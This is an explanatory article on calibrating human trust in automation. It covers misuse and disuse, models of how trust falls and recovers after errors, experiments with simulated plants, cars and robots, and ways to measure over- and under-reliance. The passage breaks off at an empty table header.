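# Repairing and recalibrating trust in automation: choosing training, supervisory direction or better displays to fit the cause

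## Trust, reliance and the two ways they go wrong

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include an autopilot, a pump controller in a chemical plant, a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and a chatbot that drafts a letter. Almost none of these systems is perfectly reliable, so their users have to judge when to leave the work to the machine. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how people make that judgement, why they often make it badly, and what can correct it.

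People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004). When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Similarly, the pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control while the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the new equipment's potential benefit.

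### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, someone who does not depend on a system has no occasion to trust or distrust it.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, drawing on a chain described by the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, the act of using the system or following its advice, is the behaviour. Other scholars place trust later in the chain, defining it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or as the state of vulnerability itself.

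Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. An operator may trust a controller but still work by hand because setting it up would take longer than the job. Self-confidence also plays a part. In a study cited by Lee and See, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In a 1994 experiment, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), the information brought people's confidence in the system closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review also finds that the field has no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and that writers often confuse it with appropriate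 reliance. Readers therefore have to check whether an experiment changed trust or reliance, since a remedy can change the first without changing the second.

A system's trustworthiness is how much trust it actually deserves for a given task under given conditions. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, stress that people act on their belief about how trustworthy a system is, and that this belief may have no evidence behind it.

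### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Lucas and colleagues' example of a warehouse robot can illustrate all three.

Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, meaning its reliability, predictability and ability. A worker trusts the robot on this basis if they think it has the control and dexterity to move boxes without hitting anyone. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. A worker may trust the robot because it has an accurate collision detector, even before seeing it avoid a collision. Purpose is why the automation exists and whether the present use falls within what its designers intended. A worker trusts the robot for its purpose if they believe its designers built it to operate safely around people.

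Purpose differs from the other bases of trust because, between people, it corresponds to goodwill, which a machine doesn't have. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions. But Lucas and colleagues warn that workers tend to assume a machine was built to protect them even where its designers never considered their safety.

Trust between people often starts from predictable behaviour and becomes faith only after a long acquaintance, but with automation the order can reverse. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators who had read a description of what a system was for began with a high level of trust in its purpose. Lee and See explain the reversal by noting that operators have no record of the system's performance on the first day, but usually have a clear statement of what it is meant to do. Lucas and colleagues describe similar early trust in ChatGPT, whose output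 many users accepted at once although some of its references turned out to be false. Trust that rests on a single basis also tends to be more volatile than trust that rests on several.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. A person over-trusts when their trust exceeds that capability and under-trusts when it falls short of it (Lee and See call under-trust "distrust"). The other two terms describe ways the match can fail even when the general level of trust looks about right.

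Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a system goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust barely moves, resolution is low. People seem to differ a good deal in resolution. In several of the studies that Lee and See review, trust followed changes in capability closely for some participants and hardly changed for others.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular occasion. An operator with high functional specificity can distinguish between parts, for example by trusting one mode of an autopilot and being wary of another. Experiments on process control suggest that people can do this, at least where the parts are distinct. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Trust has high temporal specificity when it rises and falls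 with the system's current capability, including changes caused by the surroundings, and low temporal specificity when it reflects only the long-run record.

### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, seen in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would help. Automation bias, a related term, is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information. It has become a concern for AI as well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes resulting harms that range from false legal accusations to death.

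Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the condition the alarm should detect occurs. Suppose, for example, that a dangerous fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches every such fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 11 times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who stops responding is right that most of the alarms are false, but will also ignore the real one. Whoever set the alarm's threshold is partly responsible.

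Over-trust can lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but neither link is strict. Lee and See describe experiments in which people juggling several tasks missed failures of a highly reliable automated system, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them, so workload made much of the difference. Such misses may reflect too much trust, or they may result from a sensible division of attention. Neville Moray, a psychologist who worked on trust in process control, suggested the second explanation, since monitoring takes time and attention and the system seldom fails. A missed failure therefore does not by itself prove over-trust, nor does one correct answer prove that relying on the automation was wise.

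### An aid that works less well in fog

Suppose an automated aid gives the right answer 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and that two thirds of all cases come in clear weather. Its overall accuracy is then

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60% = 80%.

An operator who has kept an accurate tally of the aid's results, without noting the weather, will expect 80% reliability every time. That is the correct average, but it is ten points too low in clear weather, where the operator under-trusts the aid, and 20 points too high in fog, where the operator over-trusts it. Because clear days are twice as common, the two errors cancel, and a researcher who asked only about trust in general would miss both. The operator's trust lacks resolution and temporal specificity because it stays the same when the aid's capability changes with the weather.

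How much accuracy this loses depends on how well the operator does alone. The table shows the share of cases that two operators get right, one who is right 75% of the time without the aid and one who is right 85% of the time. For simplicity, fog does not affect their own judgement in this example. Each follows the aid whenever they expect it to do better than they would.

| What the operator expects of the aid | Operator who is 75% accurate alone | Operator who is 85% accurate alone |
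|---|---|---|
| 70% in all weather | 75% (never follows it) | 85% (never follows it) |
| 80% in all weather | 80% (always follows it) | 85% (never follows it) |
| 90% in all weather | 80% (always follows it) | 80% (always follows it) |
| 90% in clear weather, 60% in fog | 85% (follows it in clear weather) | 88% (follows it in clear weather) |

With the same expectation of 80%, the weaker operator follows the aid in fog, where their own judgement would have served better (misuse), and the stronger operator rejects it in clear weather, where it would have helped (disuse). Raising trust to 90% does nothing for the weaker operator and lowers the stronger one's result from 85% to 80%, which is worse than having no aid. Lowering trust to 70% hurts the weaker operator and leaves the stronger one's result unchanged. Both get their best result only when their trust varies with the weather.

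Lee and See therefore advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Nearly two decades later, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, still complained of researchers who aim for maximum trust whatever the technology. They point out that a driver's trust may be well calibrated in some situations and badly calibrated in others. They would therefore measure a driver's experience by the range of situations met, not the distance covered, so someone who had driven for years only on clear motorways would still count as inexperienced in fog.

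A general range of desirable trust cannot show whether a particular person trusts a particular system too much, because the right amount depends on how well that system is working. In the fog example, "I mostly trust it" would be too little trust on one day and too much on the next. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police use and 227 about biometric payment, and matched scores on a trust questionnaire to phrases such as "I mostly trust it". They treat moderate to high trust as desirable and complete trust as a possible warning sign. This range is a reasonable starting assumption, but the study did not test it against performance. Respondents had watched a short video about each technology, and nobody compared their answers with how well a particular system worked.

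Engineers can also narrow the gap between trust and capability by improving the automation, for example by making the aid work better in fog. Lee and See raise a drawback of this approach as an open research question. Higher performance sometimes requires algorithms that operators cannot follow, and a simpler, less capable system may then give better results in use because people can tell when to rely on it.

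### Repair, dampening and recalibration

A trust violation is an act or failure of the system that lowers a person's trust in it. Trust repair is action taken afterwards to raise trust again, and trust dampening is action to lower trust that is too high. Recalibration is any correction, up or down, that brings trust closer to the system's capability. Repair and dampening are defined by the direction in which they aim to move trust, so either can make calibration worse.

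Suppose that after a week of fog, the operator in the example expects the aid to be only 60% reliable in all weather. A repair that restores the earlier expectation of 80% will look successful because trust has recovered, but the operator will again expect too much in fog and too little in clear weather. A dampening message warning that the aid often errs would keep the expectation at 60%, which is correct in fog but 30 points too low in clear weather. Recalibration would raise trust to 90% in clear weather and leave it at 60% in fog.

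Remedies fall into three broad families, close to the "system design", "training methods" and "policies and procedures" that Parasuraman and Riley hoped better understanding would improve. Training teaches operators what the system can do and where it fails, so that they know about the problem with fog before they meet it. Casner and Hutchins (2019) report that pilots now learn the basics of how people and machines work together as standard practice. In supervisory direction, people with authority over the operator give instructions, set rules, assign accountability and limit use. They might, for example, ban the aid when visibility drops below a stated distance. A transparent display shows what the system is doing, why, and with what confidence. For instance, it might show a confidence figure with each piece of advice, and that figure would fall as the fog thickens.

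## How trust falls after an error and how it returns

In many studies of trust in automation, researchers ask people how much they trust a system only once, at the end of the experiment. A single answer cannot show how far trust fell after an error or how long it took to recover. To measure that, researchers have to ask after each trial or every few minutes, then look for a rule that links each answer to what the system has just done. Several such rules exist. All treat trust as a quantity that changes with experience, but they differ in how long an error continues to affect it.

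### The pasteurisation plant

One early rule came from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied operators who could leave the plant's three controllers on automatic or do the work by hand. They rated their trust as they went along, and from time to time the plant developed a fault. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, described the ratings with a time-series equation, which predicts each value partly from the values before it. Its general form is:

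T(t) = k1·T(t−1) + k2·P(t) + k3·P(t−1) + k4·F(t) + k5·F(t−1) + e(t)

T(t) is trust on the present trial and T(t−1) is trust on the previous one, so k1 is the share of earlier trust that carries over. P is how well the plant performed, and F is the size of any fault. Both appear twice because the previous trial's performance and faults can also affect present trust. The constants k1 to k5 come from fitting the equation to the operators' ratings (k4 is negative, since faults lower trust), and e(t) is the part of trust the equation doesn't explain.

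Faults need a separate term because they can lower trust without harming the plant's output. In a later process-control experiment, operators trusted the automation less after any sign of incompetence, even if it didn't affect overall performance.

Some invented numbers show how the equation behaves. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 10, 60% of it carries over from one trial to the next, normal performance adds 3.2 each time, and a fault takes away 2. (This leaves out the terms for the previous trial's performance and fault.) Without faults, trust settles at 8, because 60% of 8 is 4.8 and adding 3.2 gives 8. A fault lasting one trial lowers it to 6, and over the next three trials it climbs to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6. If the fault persists, trust falls to 6, 4.8, 4.1 and 3.6, and eventually levels off at 3.

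Lee's operators showed the same kind of lag, with the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials. A questionnaire given right after a fault will therefore overestimate the lasting harm of a brief fault and underestimate the harm of a continuous one.

Operators' use of the controllers depended on more than trust. Lee also considered their confidence in their own manual control and each person's standing bias for or against automation. Together with trust, these explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, and the same kind of model worked again under different faults. Operators also monitored the controllers they distrusted more closely. This matters for recovery because an operator who switches a controller off and stops watching it sees none of its later successes, and may keep distrusting it after the fault is gone.

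### Counting successes and failures

A simpler rule keeps a running tally. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, model a person's trust as a number between 0 and 1:

trust = a / (a + b)

Here a stands for good experience and b for bad. Each success of the system adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting values reflect the person's earlier experience of automation in general. Researchers call this the Beta model because a and b define a Beta distribution, a curve that gives the probability of each level of trust and whose average is a / (a + b). If failures add more than successes do, trust falls faster than it rises, a pattern known as negativity bias.

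For example, a person who starts with a = 8 and b = 2 has a trust level of 8/10, or 0.80. For this person, each failure adds 2 to b and each success adds 0.5 to a. One failure raises b to 4 and lowers trust to 8/12, or 0.67. It then takes sixteen successes in a row to raise a to 16 and return trust to 16/20, or 0.80.

How long recovery takes depends on where trust stood before the failure. If T is that earlier level, the number of successes needed is

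(weight of a failure / weight of a success) × T / (1 − T).

With the same weights, someone whose trust stood at 0.50 needs only four successes to return to that level, while someone at 0.90 needs 36. After a long record, a failure lowers trust less. With a = 80 and b = 20, the same failure lowers it only from 0.80 to 0.78. Recovery still takes 16 successes, because each success also raises trust less.

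Negativity bias also has a permanent effect. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time. In ten trials, its eight successes add 4 to a and its two failures add 4 to b, so trust drifts towards 0.50 and stays there, 30 points below the system's reliability. Trust settles at 0.80 only if the person gives successes and failures equal weight. Error-free operation can restore trust after a single failure, but ordinary experience with an imperfect system may not bring trust into line with its reliability.

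In the Beta model, the effect of an experience on trust does not depend on when it happened, so a failure on the first day lowers today's trust as much as a failure this morning. In Lee's equation, the effect of a fault fades almost to nothing over time. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) take a position between these two in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*. They treat trust as an expectation that people build from remembered successes and failures, with recent or frequently repeated experiences easier to recall. Each occurrence of an experience adds t^(−d) to the strength of its memory, where t is the time since it happened and d sets how fast the memory fades. If d is 0.5, an experience from four steps ago adds half as much as one from the previous step, and one from a hundred steps ago adds a tenth as much.

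Lebiere and colleagues built this model on data from a visual search task. People looking for a target in aerial images could get an immediate hint from an automated assistant that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a hint from a human commander who was always right. After a series of these choices, the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability came close to the ratings people gave.

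### People who do not follow the average

Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model separately to each of 130 people. Each person completed 100 ten-second trials, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while checking four drone photographs for a human figure. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial. The detector was right in 62% to 70% of trials, depending on the group. After every trial, people learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it.

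Chung and Yang then sorted the participants by their average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model's predictions. Three groups emerged:

| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Pattern of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | Fairly high, and close to the model |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | Low throughout |
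| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | Large swings that the model predicts badly |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | |

On average, a failure weighed about one and a half times as much as a success, but this negativity bias came from the disbelievers, for whom a failure weighed fifteen times as much. In the largest group, successes weighed slightly more than failures. A designer who assumed that everyone overreacts to errors would therefore be wrong about most of these people.

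Disbelievers had lower total scores than the Bayesian group because they spent more time checking the detector. They accepted its output without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group. The extra checking did not give them significantly better detection scores, and it left less time for the joystick task, where they averaged 562 points out of 1,000, compared with 695.

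Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less benefit from automation, while oscillators were more outgoing and reported more positive moods. Chung and Yang used seven such traits to predict which group a person belonged to, with 70% accuracy. Classifying everyone as a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were in that group. The trait-based predictions did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, which classifying everyone the same way could not, but they are a weak basis for deciding how to treat an individual operator.

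### Breakdowns on a simulated motorway

Two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University tracked trust through a more realistic sequence of events. In one, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while travelling 23 miles of motorway in a simulated car that could steer and overtake by itself. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Early in the drive, everyone received a take-over request, in which the car reaches a limit of its design and hands control back to the driver. For about half of the participants, the car later malfunctioned. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

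Among participants who met no malfunction, average trust rose from 4.9 at the start to 5.7 after the last manoeuvre. In the other group, it fell from 5.7 to 5.1 after the malfunction, returned to 5.7 by the next rating and later reached 6.0. Trust fell less after the early take-over request and also recovered. Another request near the end lowered trust in both groups, and it had not recovered by the final rating, although that rating came after only one more short period of automated driving.

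Before this last request, people who had seen the car break down trusted it about as much as people who had not. The Ulm team treats this as successful recovery. But their trust may have been poorly calibrated, because a car that breaks down once in 23 miles gives its driver some reason for lasting doubt.

The other experiment, with 47 people, removed the take-over requests and added advance information, which is a form of training. Half the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. When the malfunction occurred, trust among uninformed drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then returned to 5.55. Trust among informed drivers did not dip significantly, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. The warning also had not significantly lowered their initial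 trust.

The result is promising but tentative, because each group had only 11 to 13 members and the team tested for a dip within each group without testing whether the dips differed between groups. In the advance information, the explanation may have helped more than the rehearsal. Everyone in the earlier experiment had met an unexplained malfunction during practice, and trust still dipped when another occurred on the main drive. However, nobody tested the effects of explanation and rehearsal separately.

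Trust can shift even when a person only watches. *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) had about 80 people watch half an hour of video in which autonomous vehicles either drove well or made mistakes such as turning into traffic. Trust scores rose after the good driving and fell after the bad. A week later, the same people watched a power plant or a robotic assembly line. Those who had seen the bad driving did not begin with less trust in the new system, and one of their two groups finished with more trust than the people who had seen good driving. Viewers could read each other's reactions, which may have strengthened the effects. They also had nothing at stake, so by Lee and See's definition the scores reflect the beliefs behind trust more than trust itself.

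None of these experiments shows what happens over months of use. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee point out that researchers commonly assume trust within a team will converge over time, although the researchers' studies typically last hours or days. On a long mission, small early events might instead lead to quite different levels of trust.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

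One popular explanation for steep falls in trust is that people expect automation to work almost flawlessly. Dzindolet and colleagues set out this idea, the "perfect automation schema", in 2003. A machine's error would contradict that expectation, whereas people expect colleagues to make mistakes, so trust in the machine should fall further and recover more slowly. Algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, is a closely related idea.

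Chung and Yang's participants mostly did not expect automation to be near-perfect. On a five-point scale measuring that belief, the Bayesian group averaged 1.88 and the oscillators 2.14. The disbelievers had the lowest average, 1.55, though they should have had the highest if disappointment were what lowered their trust. They seem to have expected little from the detector and taken its errors as confirmation.

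*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) describes an experiment in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when the aid's reliability changed, whether it improved or declined, so disappointment alone does not explain their response.

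The difference between people disappeared when the experimenters changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors. The study concludes that blaming errors on something outside the automation helps people learn when it is more or less reliable. An operator who blames fog for a wrong answer can keep trusting the aid in clear weather, whereas one who blames the aid will trust it less everywhere. Blaming an outside cause improves calibration only if that cause is real, because an operator who blamed the weather for a software fault would keep trusting the aid more than it deserves.

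The most direct recent test compared a robot with a person. For a master's thesis, Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had 40 participants build figures from blocks on spoken instructions, half of them from a humanoid robot and half from a human confederate. In the middle of three rounds, the instructor made a deliberate mistake. An apology, an explanation and a promise followed, and the last round went without error. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each round, with these average scores:

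| | After a correct round | After the mistake | After the apology and another correct round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust, human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall trust, robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Belief in competence, human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Belief in competence, robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |

Overall trust fell four times as far for the human instructor as for the robot, although the perfect automation schema predicts a larger fall for the robot. Guo's separate ratings of competence and benevolence explain much of this difference. Competence ratings started at about the same level for both instructors and fell by similar amounts. The robot started with a low score for benevolence, the belief that a partner cares about one's interests, but that score rose from 3.36 to 4.54 in the round when the robot made its mistake. By then the robot had acknowledged the error, and participants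 had had more time to get used to the robot.

Guo's result counts against the claim that people always punish machines more harshly than people. It doesn't show the reverse, since the robot had less overall trust to lose. The sample was also small, young and recruited through friends and acquaintances, and a talking humanoid is very different from a plant controller or an alarm. Across these studies, the safer claim is that trust falls when a system does worse than a particular person expected, and those expectations vary a good deal.

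### False alarms and misses

An alarm can fail in two ways that damage different behaviours, but Lee's equation and the Beta model do not distinguish between them. False alarms weaken compliance, which is acting on a warning. In research on anaesthesia that Lebiere and colleagues cite, staff judged many alarms to be false and ignored them. After a miss, people learn that silence may not mean safety, so they keep checking for danger when they could be doing other work.

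Chung and Yang's detector shows why a single trust rating is a poor guide here. The detector caught 80% of threats in every version of the experiment and raised a false alarm in 40% of the trials that contained none. Only the number of threats changed, from 10 in 100 trials to 50 in 100, and with it the meaning of each message:

| Detector's overall reliability | "Danger" was right | "Clear" was right |
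|---|---|---|
| 62% | 8 times out of 44 (18%) | 54 times out of 56 (96%) |
| 70% | 40 times out of 60 (67%) | 30 times out of 40 (75%) |

At 62%, a sensible operator would check every "Danger" and accept nearly every "Clear", whereas at 70% both messages deserve some checking. Someone who trusts the detector "about two thirds" will be about right at 70%, but at 62% they will believe "Danger" far too readily and "Clear" too little. A repair that raises trust in both messages at 62% could therefore restore belief in warnings that are mostly false. The two kinds of damage may also occur together in practice, since a person who decides the detector is bad may discount all its messages.

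### Following a robot that has just failed

People sometimes keep following a machine even after it has failed badly. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had 26 people follow a guide robot to a room, one at a time. For half of them, the robot lost its way. A few minutes later, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot directed each person towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it, although they could have left by the door they had come in by.

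People followed the robot only minutes after watching it lose its way, so forgetting cannot explain their behavior. They may have assumed that guiding people out of a fire was a separate function that still worked, or felt they had no time to weigh the alternatives. Some may also have reasoned that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger. These explanations call for different remedies, but observing that people followed the robot does not show which explanation is correct.

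## Finding out what kind of trust failure it is

Before choosing a remedy, it is necessary to find out whether people rely on the system too much or too little, and then why. Counting how often they follow wrong advice and reject right advice can show which it is, if it is known which advice was right. The cause is harder to find. For example, it was hard to establish why people followed a lost robot through smoke.

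### Two error rates

The over-reliance rate is the number of times a person accepts wrong advice, divided by all the wrong advice they receive. The under-reliance rate is the number of times they reject right advice, divided by all the right advice. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations on questions with two possible answers, and responds like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
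| Right advice | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The under-reliance rate is 20/80, or 25%, and the over-reliance rate is 15/20, or 75%. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. The operator therefore gets 60 + 5 = 65 answers right, compared with 80 if they had accepted all the advice.

This operator accepts three quarters of the aid's right recommendations and three quarters of its wrong ones, so their choices are unrelated to whether the advice is right. Someone who accepted recommendations at random, three times in four, would do equally well on average. The problem doesn't show in the total, because accepting 75 recommendations from an aid that is right 80 times looks like good calibration.

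Now suppose a trainer raises or lowers this operator's trust without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad:

| Share of all advice accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 65 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 74 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |

The two rates always add up to 100%, so a trainer who raises or lowers this operator's trust reduces one rate but increases the other. More trust raises the score, but only to a maximum of 80, when the operator accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones, and does no better than the aid alone. If accepting wrong advice did more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, this operator would do best to ignore the aid altogether. An effective remedy has to lower both rates. If the operator accepted 76 of the 80 right recommendations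 and only four of the 20 wrong ones, they would get 92 answers right, although the total accepted would have risen only from 75 to 80.

### Following advice and agreeing with it

A person who accepts wrong advice may have followed it, or may have reached the same wrong answer alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Ten checked only whether people's final decisions matched right or wrong advice, so they cannot separate these two cases. Another ten had people give their own answer before seeing the advice, a method Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter under this method, all of which are cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right.

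Suppose the operator in the example had given first answers too, and that they agreed with the aid in 62 of the 100 cases, 50 times rightly and 12 times wrongly. The other 38 cases might divide as follows:

| | Kept first answer | Switched to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 20 (incorrect self-reliance) | 10 (correct AI reliance) |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 5 (correct self-reliance) | 3 (over-reliance) |

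The final answers are the same as before, but the problem now looks less like over-trust and more like under-trust by an operator who is not very good at the task. The aid misled the operator only three times. The operator had already reached, on their own, the other 12 wrong answers they accepted. They took the aid's correct advice in only ten of the 30 cases where they needed it. The 12 shared mistakes still matter for safety, since an operator who makes the same errors as the aid cannot catch them.

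Asking people for a first answer can also change how much they rely on the AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explainable AI, cites research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing its advice. An experiment that requires a first answer may therefore find less over-reliance than the same people show at work, where the advice is on the screen from the start.

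Published rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are comparable only if they use the same denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help (under-reliance), and wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they began with the right answer (over-reliance). Those cases apparently include many in which the AI was also right, so counting only the cases with wrong advice would give a higher over-reliance rate. Both rates also varied widely with the systems' answers. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer, and under-reliance reached 64.5% when one system gave the same wrong answer as the team.

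Some common measures of reliance don't account for whether the advice is correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them: the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it. If someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. That weight may be far too high or far too low, depending on the true figure.

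### Questionnaires

At work, people may not find out which advice was right until much later. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questionnaires to ask people how much they trust the system, but must still compare the answers with what the system can do.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that tried to bring trust into line with capability. Most commonly, researchers checked whether people gave higher trust ratings to a more reliable system than to a less reliable one. But people can rank two systems correctly and still be wrong about both. If they rate their trust in a 90% reliable system at 85 out of 100 and in a 60% reliable one at 80, they probably trust the less reliable one far too much. Even that tentative conclusion assumes that a point on the trust scale equals a percentage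 point of reliability.

To measure the gap directly, Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and asked them to rate each from 0 to 100 for their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so respondents barely distinguished between ideas that researchers carefully separate. A general 30-item trust questionnaire was also less sensitive than these case-by-case ratings to what people had learned about the system beforehand.

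The team then scored calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. Which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, compared with about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but it may partly result from how the score is calculated. A person who answered 70 every time would seem well calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and poorly calibrated on a set where it was 50% accurate, even without noticing its performance.

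Another approach is to ask people whether their own trust is well calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice. The more they trusted the system, the more they believed that their trust matched its performance (a correlation of 0.63). Rehman points out that this may only reflect people's confidence in their own trust, even when that trust is excessive. He did not record which systems people chose or how well they worked. Someone who badly over-trusts a chatbot would probably report good calibration, because if they knew their trust was too high, they would already have begun to lower it.

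### Reliance logs

A log of what people do avoids the problem of asking them, but it doesn't show why they did it. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some to an automated aid. The experimenters worked out the ideal number to hand over and counted anything above it as over-trust. Wischnewski and colleagues object that some participants may simply have wanted less work.

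Logs from cars can mislead in the other direction. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which drivers described switching off partial automation by accident, for instance by pressing too hard on the steering wheel while trying to prove that their hands were on it. Other drivers had stopped paying attention, so the car handed control back to them. A log would show all of these cases as manual driving, which an analyst might take for distrust, even though the inattentive drivers had, if anything, trusted the car too much.

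Logs also need to be matched with a record of whether each piece of advice was correct. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations create test cases, for example by artificially making the AI's answer better or worse than the one a person would have reached alone. The organisers then know in advance when staff should follow the advice. This method can measure both error rates, though people who expect a drill may check more carefully than usual. A planted error must also not reach a real patient or customer.

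### Eye tracking

Eye tracking can follow attention continuously without interrupting the work. People who distrust a system should keep checking it, so their eyes should move around more than those of people who trust it too much. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tested this on ten people who watched moving targets on a map and accepted or rejected automated alerts. The alert system's reliability ranged from 50% to 90%. A program trained on the participants' eye movements recognised 88% of the periods of under-trust but only 51% of the periods of over-trust, and it mistook nearly all the rest for well-calibrated trust. An automatic warning based on this program would miss about half the cases of over-trust.

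Even these figures depend on questionnaires. Participants rated their trust after every six alerts, and the team used the Beta model to estimate trust between ratings. They then labelled a period as over-trust if the trust score, out of 100, was more than 5% above the system's percentage reliability. This assumes that a score of 70 is right for a system that is 70% reliable. If that assumption is wrong, some of the labels used to train the program are wrong too, and it will reproduce those errors.

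Eye movements also change for reasons unrelated to trust. Drivers look further ahead when a car steers itself, and *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests this may be because people find it harder to predict a car's path when they aren't steering. Eye trackers also introduce errors. The one in *Adaptive automation* lost sight of some drivers' eyes more often than others', which could make those drivers look less attentive than they were. Researchers can also mistake chance for a pattern when they test many measures of gaze. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, automation appeared to affect when drivers first looked at one pedestrian who didn't step out, but not at a matching pedestrian who did. Since the two looked identical at that moment, the researchers suspect a false positive. The study found clearer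 evidence that drivers responded later to hazards under partial automation than when driving manually.

### Possible causes and their signs

Once investigators know the direction of the error, they can look for its cause. The signs below are inferred from how each cause should work and have not been validated as a checklist. Several causes may operate together.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
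|---|---|
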